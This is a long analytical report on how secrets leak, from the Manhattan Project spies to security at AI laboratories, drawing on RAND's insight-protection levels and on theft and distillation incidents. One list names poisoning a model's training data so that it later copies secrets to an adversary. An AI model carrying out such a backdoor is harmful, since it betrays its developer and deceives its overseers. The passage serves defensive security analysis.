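These measures worked against Germany and Japan. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history, scientists in both countries heard rumours, but neither country got a spy into the project. The Soviet Union got several in. Investigators caught some suspects at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and dismissed them or had them drafted into the Army and posted elsewhere. But Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015) that opening letters and tapping phones caught no spies at Los Alamos.

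### Who spied and what reached Moscow

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain and came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists. Groves later claimed that the British had vouched for Fuchs and refused to let the Americans investigate him. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he contacted Soviet intelligence in 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, passed information through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. According to OSTI, Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were at Los Alamos at the same time, and none knew the other two were spying. In 2019, historians named a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer.

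Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, spied on the project's Canadian branch. OSTI says that his colleague Bruno Pontecorvo did too, although Pontecorvo always denied it. Historians know several other spies only by their code names. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who the stranger was.

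That makes about ten spies. If 125,000 people worked on the project for three years, about 27 per million became spies each year, more than six times Grimes's rate. The figure is rough, since some of the ten worked on the edges of the project, but it shows how much the rate depends on circumstances. Most of the spies volunteered because they sympathised with communism, and the Soviet Union was an ally at the time.

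American officials did not know how much they had lost. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1951), which oversaw the atomic programme for Congress, reported no known case of successful atomic spying against the United States since mid-1946. Yet Donald Maclean, the Cambridge spy who fled in 1951, had been a British liaison to the American atomic agency in 1947 and 1948.

By the end of the war, Soviet intelligence had about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in its safes, according to extracts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb in *Notes on Dark Sun*. The most useful information may have been Fuchs's warning about a problem with plutonium, which he gave the Soviet Union before it had any plutonium to test. American physicists had planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from a reactor gives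 off stray neutrons, which would set off the chain reaction too early and ruin the explosion. They switched to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode.

### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project range from none to about three years. The US Office of Scientific and Technical Information says that spying probably brought the bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, and the Federation of American Scientists reports estimates of about two years. David Holloway, who wrote a standard history of the project, thought that without spies the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Another historian, Michael Gordin, has questioned whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen results so laboriously.

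The estimates of time saved differ partly because a bomb needs both a design and enough plutonium or enriched uranium, known as fissile material. If making the plutonium takes four years and designing the bomb takes three, spies who cut the design work to one year save the country no time, because the finished design has to wait for the plutonium. If the design would have taken six years without them, they save two years. A historian's estimate therefore depends on a guess about how long the design would have taken, and on whether stolen papers also sped up the reactors.

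Wellerstein compared how long the United States and the Soviet Union each took to get from a first experimental reactor to a first large one. The Americans took about 22 months and the Soviets about 19. If spying accounted for the three-month difference, he wrote, it did not save much time. He called the comparison rough, and it may understate the help from spying, because a country devastated by war might have taken much longer without it.

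Fuchs's warning about plutonium probably saved more time. Los Alamos needed about a year after discovering the problem to test an implosion bomb. The first large Soviet reactor did not start until June 1948, so without the warning Soviet physicists might have discovered in 1949 that they had to start their bomb design again.

For the Soviet bomb project, uranium was a bigger obstacle than any missing document. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get uranium. The United States had bought ore from the Belgian Congo, and American troops had removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was about to occupy. A Soviet team found another 100 tons hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, reportedly said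 that this find saved a year in building the first reactor. The find may therefore have saved almost as much time as all the spies did by OSTI's lowest estimate.

By 1951, over 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project, and about half of them were mining or looking for uranium. A uranium bomb has a simpler design, but the Soviet Union had no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so it first built a copy of the American plutonium bomb. The Americans were shocked in 1949 at how quickly the Soviet Union had built its bomb, but Kurchatov had first promised one by 1947.

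### Skills that are missing from the documents

Part of the delay came from the need for tacit knowledge, the practical skill missing from documents. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist, and Graham Spinardi, his colleague at the University of Edinburgh, studied its role in nuclear weapons by examining the history and interviewing designers. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, the opposite of tacit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore copy and send in a document.

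MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a British newspaper article, gives the example of riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain. Similarly, the engine maker's furnace schedule gives the temperatures, but the furnace team may also know that one sensor reads slightly low, or what a mould looks like just before it cracks, and may never have thought to write this down.

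*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) argues that if designers stopped work without training successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb and could not simply copy it. Its evidence includes the Soviet copy of the American bomb, which took slightly longer to develop than the original. Britain also began by trying to copy the American bomb, and several of its scientists had worked on that bomb, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a different design. American designers interviewed for the paper said that even computer programs with up to a million lines of code could not replace human judgement.

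These cases don't show how much a lack of skill mattered by itself, because the Soviet bomb also had to wait for plutonium and Britain had less money than the United States. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes two cases in which materials were less of a problem.

The first is Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory that opened in California in 1952. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed badly. One explosion was too weak to knock down the tower that held the device. However, Livermore was testing new designs and materials, so its failures are weaker evidence of how hard it is to copy a proven bomb.

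The other is Pakistan. According to press reports, China gave it a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis thinks this barely sped up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build a bomb. But the reports may be wrong. Pakistan also waited until 1998 to test a bomb, so outsiders can't easily tell when it could first make one.

Evidence also suggests that designing a bomb is not the hard part. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts that in the 1960s, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. They produced a design that the laboratory thought credible, but they did not have to build it or make the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

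Tacit knowledge can become less important as a technology matures. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with the right touch. Now laboratories can buy a machine that does it. A thief who steals the recipe for such a technology may only need to buy the equipment. For newer technologies, hiring someone who has done the work is often better than stealing the recipe. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read the inventor's papers but often needed one of his students to make it work.

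Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but probably won't stop it. This seems fair, since every country he discusses that kept trying long enough got a bomb.

### Whether stolen plans are enough to copy a fighter aircraft

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argue that weapons have become so complex, and so much harder to copy, that imitation no longer saves time or money. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, which had made older battleships obsolete. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter aircraft, even though its hackers had stolen data on them.

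Gilli and Gilli argue that a complex weapon has many parts that must all work almost perfectly. In War on the Rocks, they write that tiny imperfections can cause a whole system to fail or make an aircraft vulnerable to an enemy's defences. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of the F-35, a single-engine American fighter for which even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high. A rival with complete engine drawings would still have to make each part to that standard. Gilli and Gilli thought China had failed to build reliable, powerful engines because it had not mastered the materials and manufacturing processes.

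Writing in The Washington Post, they also say a theft would help a country that has nearly finished developing a technology. They cite engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, who estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. Details of how to make one material could be what such a country needs to finish. The engine maker's casting process would therefore be much more useful to a rival whose blades almost work than to a country that has never built a jet engine.

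China's progress is the main evidence against Gilli and Gilli. In 2014, before they published their article, a witness told a commission that advises Congress on China that investment, better manufacturing and "a healthy dose of espionage" had made Chinese weapons good enough for many buyers, at much lower prices (USCC, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*). Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article in the same journal (*Correspondence*, 2019). Since 2021, China has shown its J-20 stealth fighter flying with Chinese engines, although outsiders can't measure the engines' reliability.

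Gilli and Gilli make a good case that stolen data was not enough to let China catch up quickly. Their claim that imitation saves no time is harder to prove, because nobody knows how long China would have taken without stolen data. They also chose one of the hardest weapons to copy. A simpler weapon, such as a small drone, has fewer parts that can go wrong.

A thief may also want to counter a weapon rather than copy it. A foreign air force that learns how an aircraft appears on radar can adjust its own radars to find it, which takes much less industry than building the aircraft.

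### What different stolen items demand

How soon a thief benefits from a theft depends largely on what it stole.

| Stolen item | What the thief still needs | What the theft saves |
|---|---|---|
| Working file, such as an exploit or the program for a drilling laser | A computer or machine that can run it | Nearly all the development work |
| Design, such as the drawings of a turbine blade | Materials, a manufacturing process and testing | Most of the design work |
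| Recipe, such as the furnace schedule | Similar equipment and skilled staff | Much of the trial and error |
| Hint about which approach works | Researchers who can develop it | Experiments that would have failed |

A working file is the most dangerous to lose. Its owner has the least time to respond, and the thief can use it without understanding it, as with the Chinese copy of an NSA exploit. But files go out of date, and a thief who doesn't understand an exploit may be unable to adapt it once a fix is out.

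A thief's ability to use a stolen recipe depends mostly on the equipment and experience it already has. A rival engine maker with similar furnaces and an experienced team might use a stolen furnace schedule within months. A country without either would have to develop them first, and by then the schedule's owner might have a better process. The owner of a recipe therefore has most to fear from its closest competitors.

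### Why a hint can be worth so much

Suppose there are ten ways to stop a turbine blade from cracking, only one of them works, and each takes a year to test. A firm that tries them one at a time, in random order, will need 5.5 years on average. If a former employee of the engine maker tells the firm which one works, it needs only one year. If he never learned which one works but remembers five that failed, the firm still has five to try, which takes three years on average and saves two and a half years.

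A rich rival can test all ten at once and finish in a year without any hint. The hint would save it nine tenths of the cost, but no time. Both the American and Soviet bomb projects pursued several methods in parallel because they were in a hurry. A hint saves the most time for a rival that can afford only a few experiments at once. It is worth little if the experiments are quick and cheap, or if the rival can't carry out the approach that works.

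The most basic hint is that something is possible. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build an atomic bomb and made it the country's top priority. His spies had been reporting on the American project for years, but their reports had not persuaded him to spend nearly as much.

Something similar happened with the hydrogen bomb. In the summer of 1949, Soviet physicists recommended that the government go ahead with one. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the atomic project, did nothing because he was preoccupied with the first atomic test. At the end of January 1950, President Truman announced, without giving any technical information, that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them within a month.

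After the war, some American scientists argued that the only real atomic secret was that the bomb worked, and that Hiroshima had given it away. Groves and other generals thought the secret lay in the industrial know-how, and that guarding it would slow a rival down and make its bomb more expensive. Wellerstein thinks both had a point, because they disagreed about what secrecy was for. The scientists were right that it could not prevent other countries from building a bomb, but the generals only wanted to delay them.

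The government gave away many other hints itself. Days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had made the bomb. Groves approved it because it left out the most technical details. According to Gordin, Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium and a list of problems to solve. He thinks Groves's critics were more right than wrong about the harm.

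Hints are also hard to protect. An engineer can pass one on in a sentence, without copying a file that a monitoring program might notice. She may even reveal one by accident if she frowns when a colleague at her new firm proposes something she knows will fail. Compartments are less useful for hints than for recipes, because researchers who can't see each other's results repeat each other's failures. Purchases can also give a hint away. If the engine maker suddenly orders large amounts of a rare metal, its competitors may guess what is in the new alloy.

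A sudden drop in publications can reveal secret research. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American scientists had almost stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to warn him. The Western scientists had stopped publishing to keep their results from Germany.

A leaked hint is even harder to tell from independent discovery than other thefts are, because it leaves no stolen document for the owner to find.

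### When the thief doubts what it has

Stolen information is useful only if somebody believes it. In October 1941, Moscow received a British report concluding that a uranium bomb was feasible. The source was probably the civil servant John Cairncross, though he denied it. Holloway says nothing happened, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Nearly a year passed before Stalin ordered work to begin, and by then he had also heard about German research.

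A second source helps a thief check whether stolen information is accurate. Hall's reports on implosion were less detailed than Fuchs's, but Moscow could compare the two. Two spies who don't know about each other are unlikely to make the same mistake, although a government planting false information could give it to both.

Soviet scientists also had to check the stolen results. Kurchatov could not tell most of them where his information came from, so he couldn't just give them the answers. Many thought that another group was working on the same problem, or that he had remarkable intuition. The Soviet Union protected its spies with its own need-to-know rules, so most of the people who could have used the stolen information never saw it. Checking a result is usually quicker than discovering it, so Gordin's suggestion that the spies may have saved no time seems too strong. But they certainly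 saved less time than the number of stolen pages might suggest.

Stolen information can also be genuine but wrong. In 1948, Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a 1946 American design for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet government set up two groups to study how to build one, and showed the stolen design to only one of them. Around 1950, American scientists found that the design would not work, but by then Fuchs had confessed and could not pass this on. The group with the design kept working on it for several more years. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953.

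## How well AI laboratories can protect what they know

AI laboratories have two main kinds of technical secret, model weights and algorithmic insights, and they can protect the weights far better. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a laboratory can keep them on a few guarded servers. Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They are spread through researchers' code, messages and memories, and some can be stated in a sentence. AI developers have lost insights and other know-how several times since 2023, though not every reported theft involved a real secret.

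### Why weights are easier to lock up than insights

The weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, thinks stealing such a file is difficult but possible. Copying two terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, so a laboratory can limit how much data leaves its servers and watch for large transfers. A one-page description of a training technique would take less than a thousandth of a second to send over the same connection, and an employee could also memorise it.

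A model's weights need careful guarding because the servers that answer customers' questions must hold a copy. Sharing them even with selected outsiders is risky. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a language model, only to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network, and anyone with a suitable computer could run the model.

Stolen weights give a thief one model, which is usable immediately but which newer models soon overtake. A stolen algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough chips, data and engineers to apply it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method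 before its inventors published it could have made all their later language models more useful.

The RAND researchers also cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory using two-year-old techniques needs about eight times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

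### What makes an insight hard to protect

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, an insight is harder to protect if it is small, if many employees need it, if copies are in many places, or if outsiders can infer it from the product. A laboratory can hide a training trick that leaves no trace in the model's answers. It can't hide the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, because customers can see the model doing it. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to carry away, but its main idea may not be.

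The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is one of the most important ideas in the field. Google published it in 2017, but they say that somebody could otherwise have given it away in a phone call or at a party.

They list 44 ways an adversary could obtain insights. Of these, 38 come from RAND's 2024 study of how to protect weights. They added six because people can see, hear and remember insights:

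- filming or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- drawing out an employee in conversation
- learning from former employees
- tampering with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the adversary can reach

The experts RAND consulted thought that even an amateur could exploit leaked passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. They worried most about people, including employees who say too much at conferences. A laboratory's own AI tools can also reveal secrets, since a coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may suggest a secret technique to a programmer who isn't allowed to open the file it came from.

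These findings depend on the judgement of 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten taking part remotely. Most were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They probably knew more about how spies and hackers work than about which insights matter or how much researchers need to share. They gave their ratings before AI models could take over a simulated company network for a few hundred dollars, so they may have underrated what a small team of hackers can now do.

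### Five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each meant to stop a stronger adversary than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and the measures for protecting model weights at the same level.

| Level | Adversary it should stop | How staff share insights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Any employee can read anything |
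| 2 | A skilled hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Named compartments with access lists, which the company's login system enforces |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a government's help | Each compartment has its own encryption keys |
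| 5 | A thousand specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a government's help | Compartments have separate buildings, staff and suppliers |

The researchers think most leading AI developers may already have many of the measures for levels 1 and 2. They compare level 3 to what security-conscious defence contractors already do. They are least confident about level 5, saying only that somebody "could plausibly" claim it would stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

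A laboratory can't gather all its insights in one place and guard that place, so the system relies on compartments, which limit how much any one person knows. The RAND researchers imagine a company that has found a cheaper way to train models. A researcher who selects training data needs to know how the choice of data affects the new method. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team that developed the method sends her a summary of what she needs. At level 3, the company logs the transfer, and an unusual pattern of requests sets off an alert. At level 4, two people must approve the summary, and her copy has a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked.

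Limiting access matters even more for preventing leaks by people who change jobs than by spies. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 employees can read about a new method, a tenth of them leave for other AI companies each year, and each leaver has a 5 percent chance of passing it on. At least one leaver will almost certainly pass it on within a year. If only 50 people know the method, the chance falls to about 23 percent. At Grimes's rate of 4 deliberate disclosures per million people a year, the chance that any of the 2,000 would deliberately disclose it in a year is under 1 percent.

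Even the data researcher's summary could help a rival, who would learn from it that a cheaper method exists and roughly what kind of data suits it. Compartments also hinder research, as Oppenheimer argued at Los Alamos.

### What levels 4 and 5 would cost researchers

At level 4, a researcher handling the company's insights would use computers not connected to the internet. She could not bring her phone into secure areas or use an AI coding assistant that runs on another company's servers. She could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. Security staff would screen her when she left. She would have to report personal relationships, get approval for publications, and follow strict rules on foreign travel and social media. The company would also require her to take holidays, in case someone discovered something suspicious while she was away.

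At level 5, a researcher could not work on insights remotely. She might have to live on site, her travel would be restricted, and she would need a security clearance or similar vetting. If the company relied on government clearances, this could exclude many foreign researchers, since agencies generally clear only US citizens. She could not ask a team in another compartment a question directly, because she would not know who was on it. Her request would go through an administrator, and somebody would eventually carry an approved summary on a disc or drive to a handover point.

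The researchers warn that arranging the buildings and vetting could take years and might need government help. They don't estimate how much money this would cost or how much research time would be lost. Several of their experts with a background in cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals were worth the expense, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought them essential against a foreign state.

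### What RAND left to the laboratories

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not say which insights a laboratory should protect, or whether protection at level 3 or above is worth the cost. They did not estimate the damage from the theft of any particular insight, or rank the measures within each level. They took no position on whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society.

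Laboratories still have to decide how long each insight is worth protecting, which may be the hardest part. The researchers note that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years, depending partly on how soon others find them. If a rival will probably discover a technique within six months, a building that takes three years to finish can't protect it. Level 4 or 5 security therefore makes sense only for a laboratory that expects to keep producing valuable insights, or that has a few it thinks others won't find.

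### Thefts and leaks at AI developers

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, more than a year after it happened. The newspaper reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Toner, citing the Times, counts the intrusion as a theft of algorithmic secrets. Outsiders still don't know which techniques the messages discussed, so they can't judge how much the intruder gained.

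Courts have examined one theft from Google in much more detail. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal account on Google's own cloud storage service, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his identification card while he was in China so that he would appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

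The stolen pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. The Justice Department's list does not include any model's weights or recipe. Toner also points out that a chip design is of limited use to a thief who can't get an advanced factory to make the chip. But RAND counts methods for spreading training over many chips as insights, so some of the stolen software documents probably qualify.

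In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the trade secret convictions. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

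On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought this understated the seriousness of what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too.

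In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

Ding's sentence weakens the case that firms with important secrets can count on nearly as much deterrence as governments. A Taiwanese court gave Chen Li-ming ten years for stealing from TSMC, while Ding got less than one year for stealing from Google. An engineer might risk a year in prison for the chance to run his own company.

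Laboratories have also published things by mistake. In 2023 the security firm Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal files while sharing some training data. The files included passwords and more than 30,000 staff messages. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a public release. The code showed how Anthropic gets its model to plan and carry out tasks, which RAND would count as an insight. But the release contained no weights, and customers already had a hard-to-read copy of the program.

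According to Toner, hackers stole four terabytes of data in April 2026 from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. She thinks much of it could help train advanced models. Several laboratories may therefore have lost secrets without anyone breaking into their own networks.

| Incident | What got out | Was it a real secret? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI intrusion, 2023 | Staff messages about how OpenAI develops its technology | Yes, but nobody has said which techniques |
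| Ding's theft from Google, 2022–2023 | Documents on chips, networking and software for AI data centres | Yes, a jury found that they were trade secrets |
| Microsoft's mistake, found in 2023 | Passwords, messages and other internal files | Yes, though probably few were insights |
| Anthropic's mistake, 2026 | Source code of a programming tool | Yes, but only part of what makes the tool work |
| Mercor breach, 2026 | Training data | Probably, for much of it |
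| Distillation campaigns, reported in 2026 | Models' answers to millions of requests | No, the companies sell these answers |

### What distillation can take

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Laboratories often distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. In early 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic said that Chinese companies were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic, which gave the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

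These figures come from a competitor that had to distinguish customers who were distilling from ordinary heavy users. Still, Toner told the Senate committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling.

Distillation does not give the copier the model's weights or the laboratory's training methods. Toner described it as a way to speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by producing training data. If the average answer was 500 words long, the 16 million answers would total 8 billion words, or 0.4 percent of a two-trillion-word training collection. A company could not build a model from that alone, but it could use the answers to improve a model it had already trained, for example by training it further on a better model's solutions to hard programming problems.

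A laboratory sells its model's answers to almost anyone who pays, so they are not secret in the way a recipe is. The companies that accused Chinese competitors of distillation called it a breach of their terms of service. Toner thinks distillation might count as improperly acquiring a trade secret if it let a competitor recreate the laboratory's training data, but this is legally uncertain.

Customers can sometimes extract part of a model's secret weights. RAND's researchers note that outsiders recovered one layer of the weights of some OpenAI models just by sending them ordinary requests. That layer was only a small part of each model.

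A laboratory can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts, but it will also block some legitimate customers. Perfect security on its own network wouldn't solve this problem, because a laboratory that sells a model's answers can't keep them from its competitors.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness, a series of essays about the future of AI, that within 12 to 24 months "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match human experts in most fields. OpenAI had dismissed him that April, so he knew its security from the inside but may also have held a grudge.

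Aschenbrenner argued that thousands of people had access to the laboratories' most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal limits on access. He thought only a few dozen people needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Secrets got out at parties in San Francisco, and a Chinese laboratory could hire somebody who knew them. He thought the laboratories could protect their secrets, and pointed to financial trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

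He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that all the American laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research and code every night. Andreessen was arguing that when many people have access to a secret, adversaries already know it. He offered no evidence that China had infiltrated the laboratories.

Aschenbrenner's 24 months ended in June 2026. Of the incidents above, Ding's theft and the OpenAI intrusion happened before he wrote. The Mercor breach and Anthropic's publishing mistake fell within the two years, but neither is known to have given China a key breakthrough, so there is no public proof that he was right.

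That does not show he was wrong, because the public may not learn of a successful theft for decades, as with John Cairncross at Bletchley Park. On RAND's scale, defending against a leading state requires at least level 4. If most laboratories were at level 2 or 3, a determined Chinese operation would have had a good chance of success.

Distillation is weak evidence against Andreessen's version. A company that received an American laboratory's code every night would have had less reason to open thousands of accounts and ask the laboratory's models millions of questions. But distillation is cheap enough to be worth doing even for a company that had the code. Chinese intelligence might also have stolen the code without giving it to the companies that used distillation, much as Soviet intelligence kept its stolen documents from most Soviet scientists.

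The reasoning model is the breakthrough closest to Aschenbrenner's description. He expected the next advances to come from methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained this way to reason at length. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper on its training method. A key technique had reached China within eight months of the forecast. But DeepSeek may not have needed a spy, because it could see from o1 that the approach worked and had researchers capable of working out the rest.

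At least one valuable American technique probably reached a Chinese laboratory in those two years through a conversation or a new employee, because there were so many opportunities. There is much weaker evidence that China got breakthroughs it could not soon have found for itself. Aschenbrenner did not say which breakthroughs he meant or how anyone would recognise a leak, so it may never be clear whether his forecast was right.

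### Why the gap between open and closed models does not measure theft

In 2026 Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, found that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, while developers keep the weights of closed models private. Many of the best open models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the gap can look like a measure of how fast American secrets leak.

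Aschenbrenner would have reason to read a gap of four months as a sign that secrets got out quickly. He expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead once they stopped publishing their methods, unless their secrets leaked. But competitors can catch up without theft or leaks, by reading published research, hiring experienced staff, distilling closed models and making the same discoveries themselves.

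Publication still spreads know-how, even though the leading American laboratories publish much less than they used to. When DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, developers everywhere could use the method. Hiring also spreads know-how, often legally. Toner says researchers frequently carry algorithmic secrets in their heads from one company or country to another. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. She told the senators that Chinese AI researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the idea that they rely entirely on theft.

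Theft and honest work can produce the same gap between laboratories. Suppose an American laboratory discovers a technique in January and releases a model that uses it in July. One competitor steals the technique in February, but needs nine months to adapt its software and train a model, which it releases in November. Another competitor first learns what is possible from the American model in July, works out a similar technique, and also releases a model in November. Both are four months behind, so an observer can't tell from the release dates which one stole the technique.

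The gap Epoch measures between open and closed models also depends on which models it compares. Some open models are American, and they can narrow the gap without any secrets leaving the country. A laboratory may use a closed model internally for months before selling it, so open models may be further behind the best closed models than they appear from public releases. A developer can also make up for worse techniques by using more computing power or focusing narrowly on what the tests measure.

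Even a sudden change in the gap would be hard to interpret. If it shrank from four months to two, Chinese companies might have stolen something, or an American company might have released an unusually good open model. If it grew to a year, American laboratories might have improved their security, or Chinese companies might have run short of chips.

Investigators need evidence about particular techniques to detect theft. Check Point could show that Chinese hackers had copied an NSA exploit because both versions contained the same arbitrary numbers. Stolen AI code might contain similar oddities, and hidden marks in documents could help a laboratory trace a leaked copy. But if a researcher explains a technique to a competitor in conversation, investigators may have nothing to compare.

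## Proposed secrecy norms for advanced AI research

Researchers disagree about whom an AI laboratory should tell when it finds a better training method. Some think it should publish nearly everything. Others want it to withhold particular results, keep most findings within small groups, or do the work under government classification. The best choice depends partly on how long secrets last and partly on who needs to know about the dangers of advanced AI.

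### Publishing by default

In the 2010s the leading AI companies published much of their research. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), researchers routinely posted papers on a free public website before peer review. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, said at its launch in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could dominate everyone else. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, an analysis for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, agreed that many people had good reason to fear such a concentration of power.

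Publishing by default also makes sense if secrets get out quickly, because secrecy would then slow a laboratory's own researchers more than its rivals. The 1970 Task Force on Secrecy wanted to open up most military research on similar grounds.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed the benefits of publishing AI research against its effect on competition. He thought publication would spread useful techniques and help a laboratory recruit, since researchers build their reputations on published work. But if every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the leader. If the leader finished a very advanced system but needed, say, six more months to build and test safety controls, it might have to skip that work or lose its lead to close competitors. It would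 also struggle to adopt any safety measure that made its system slower.

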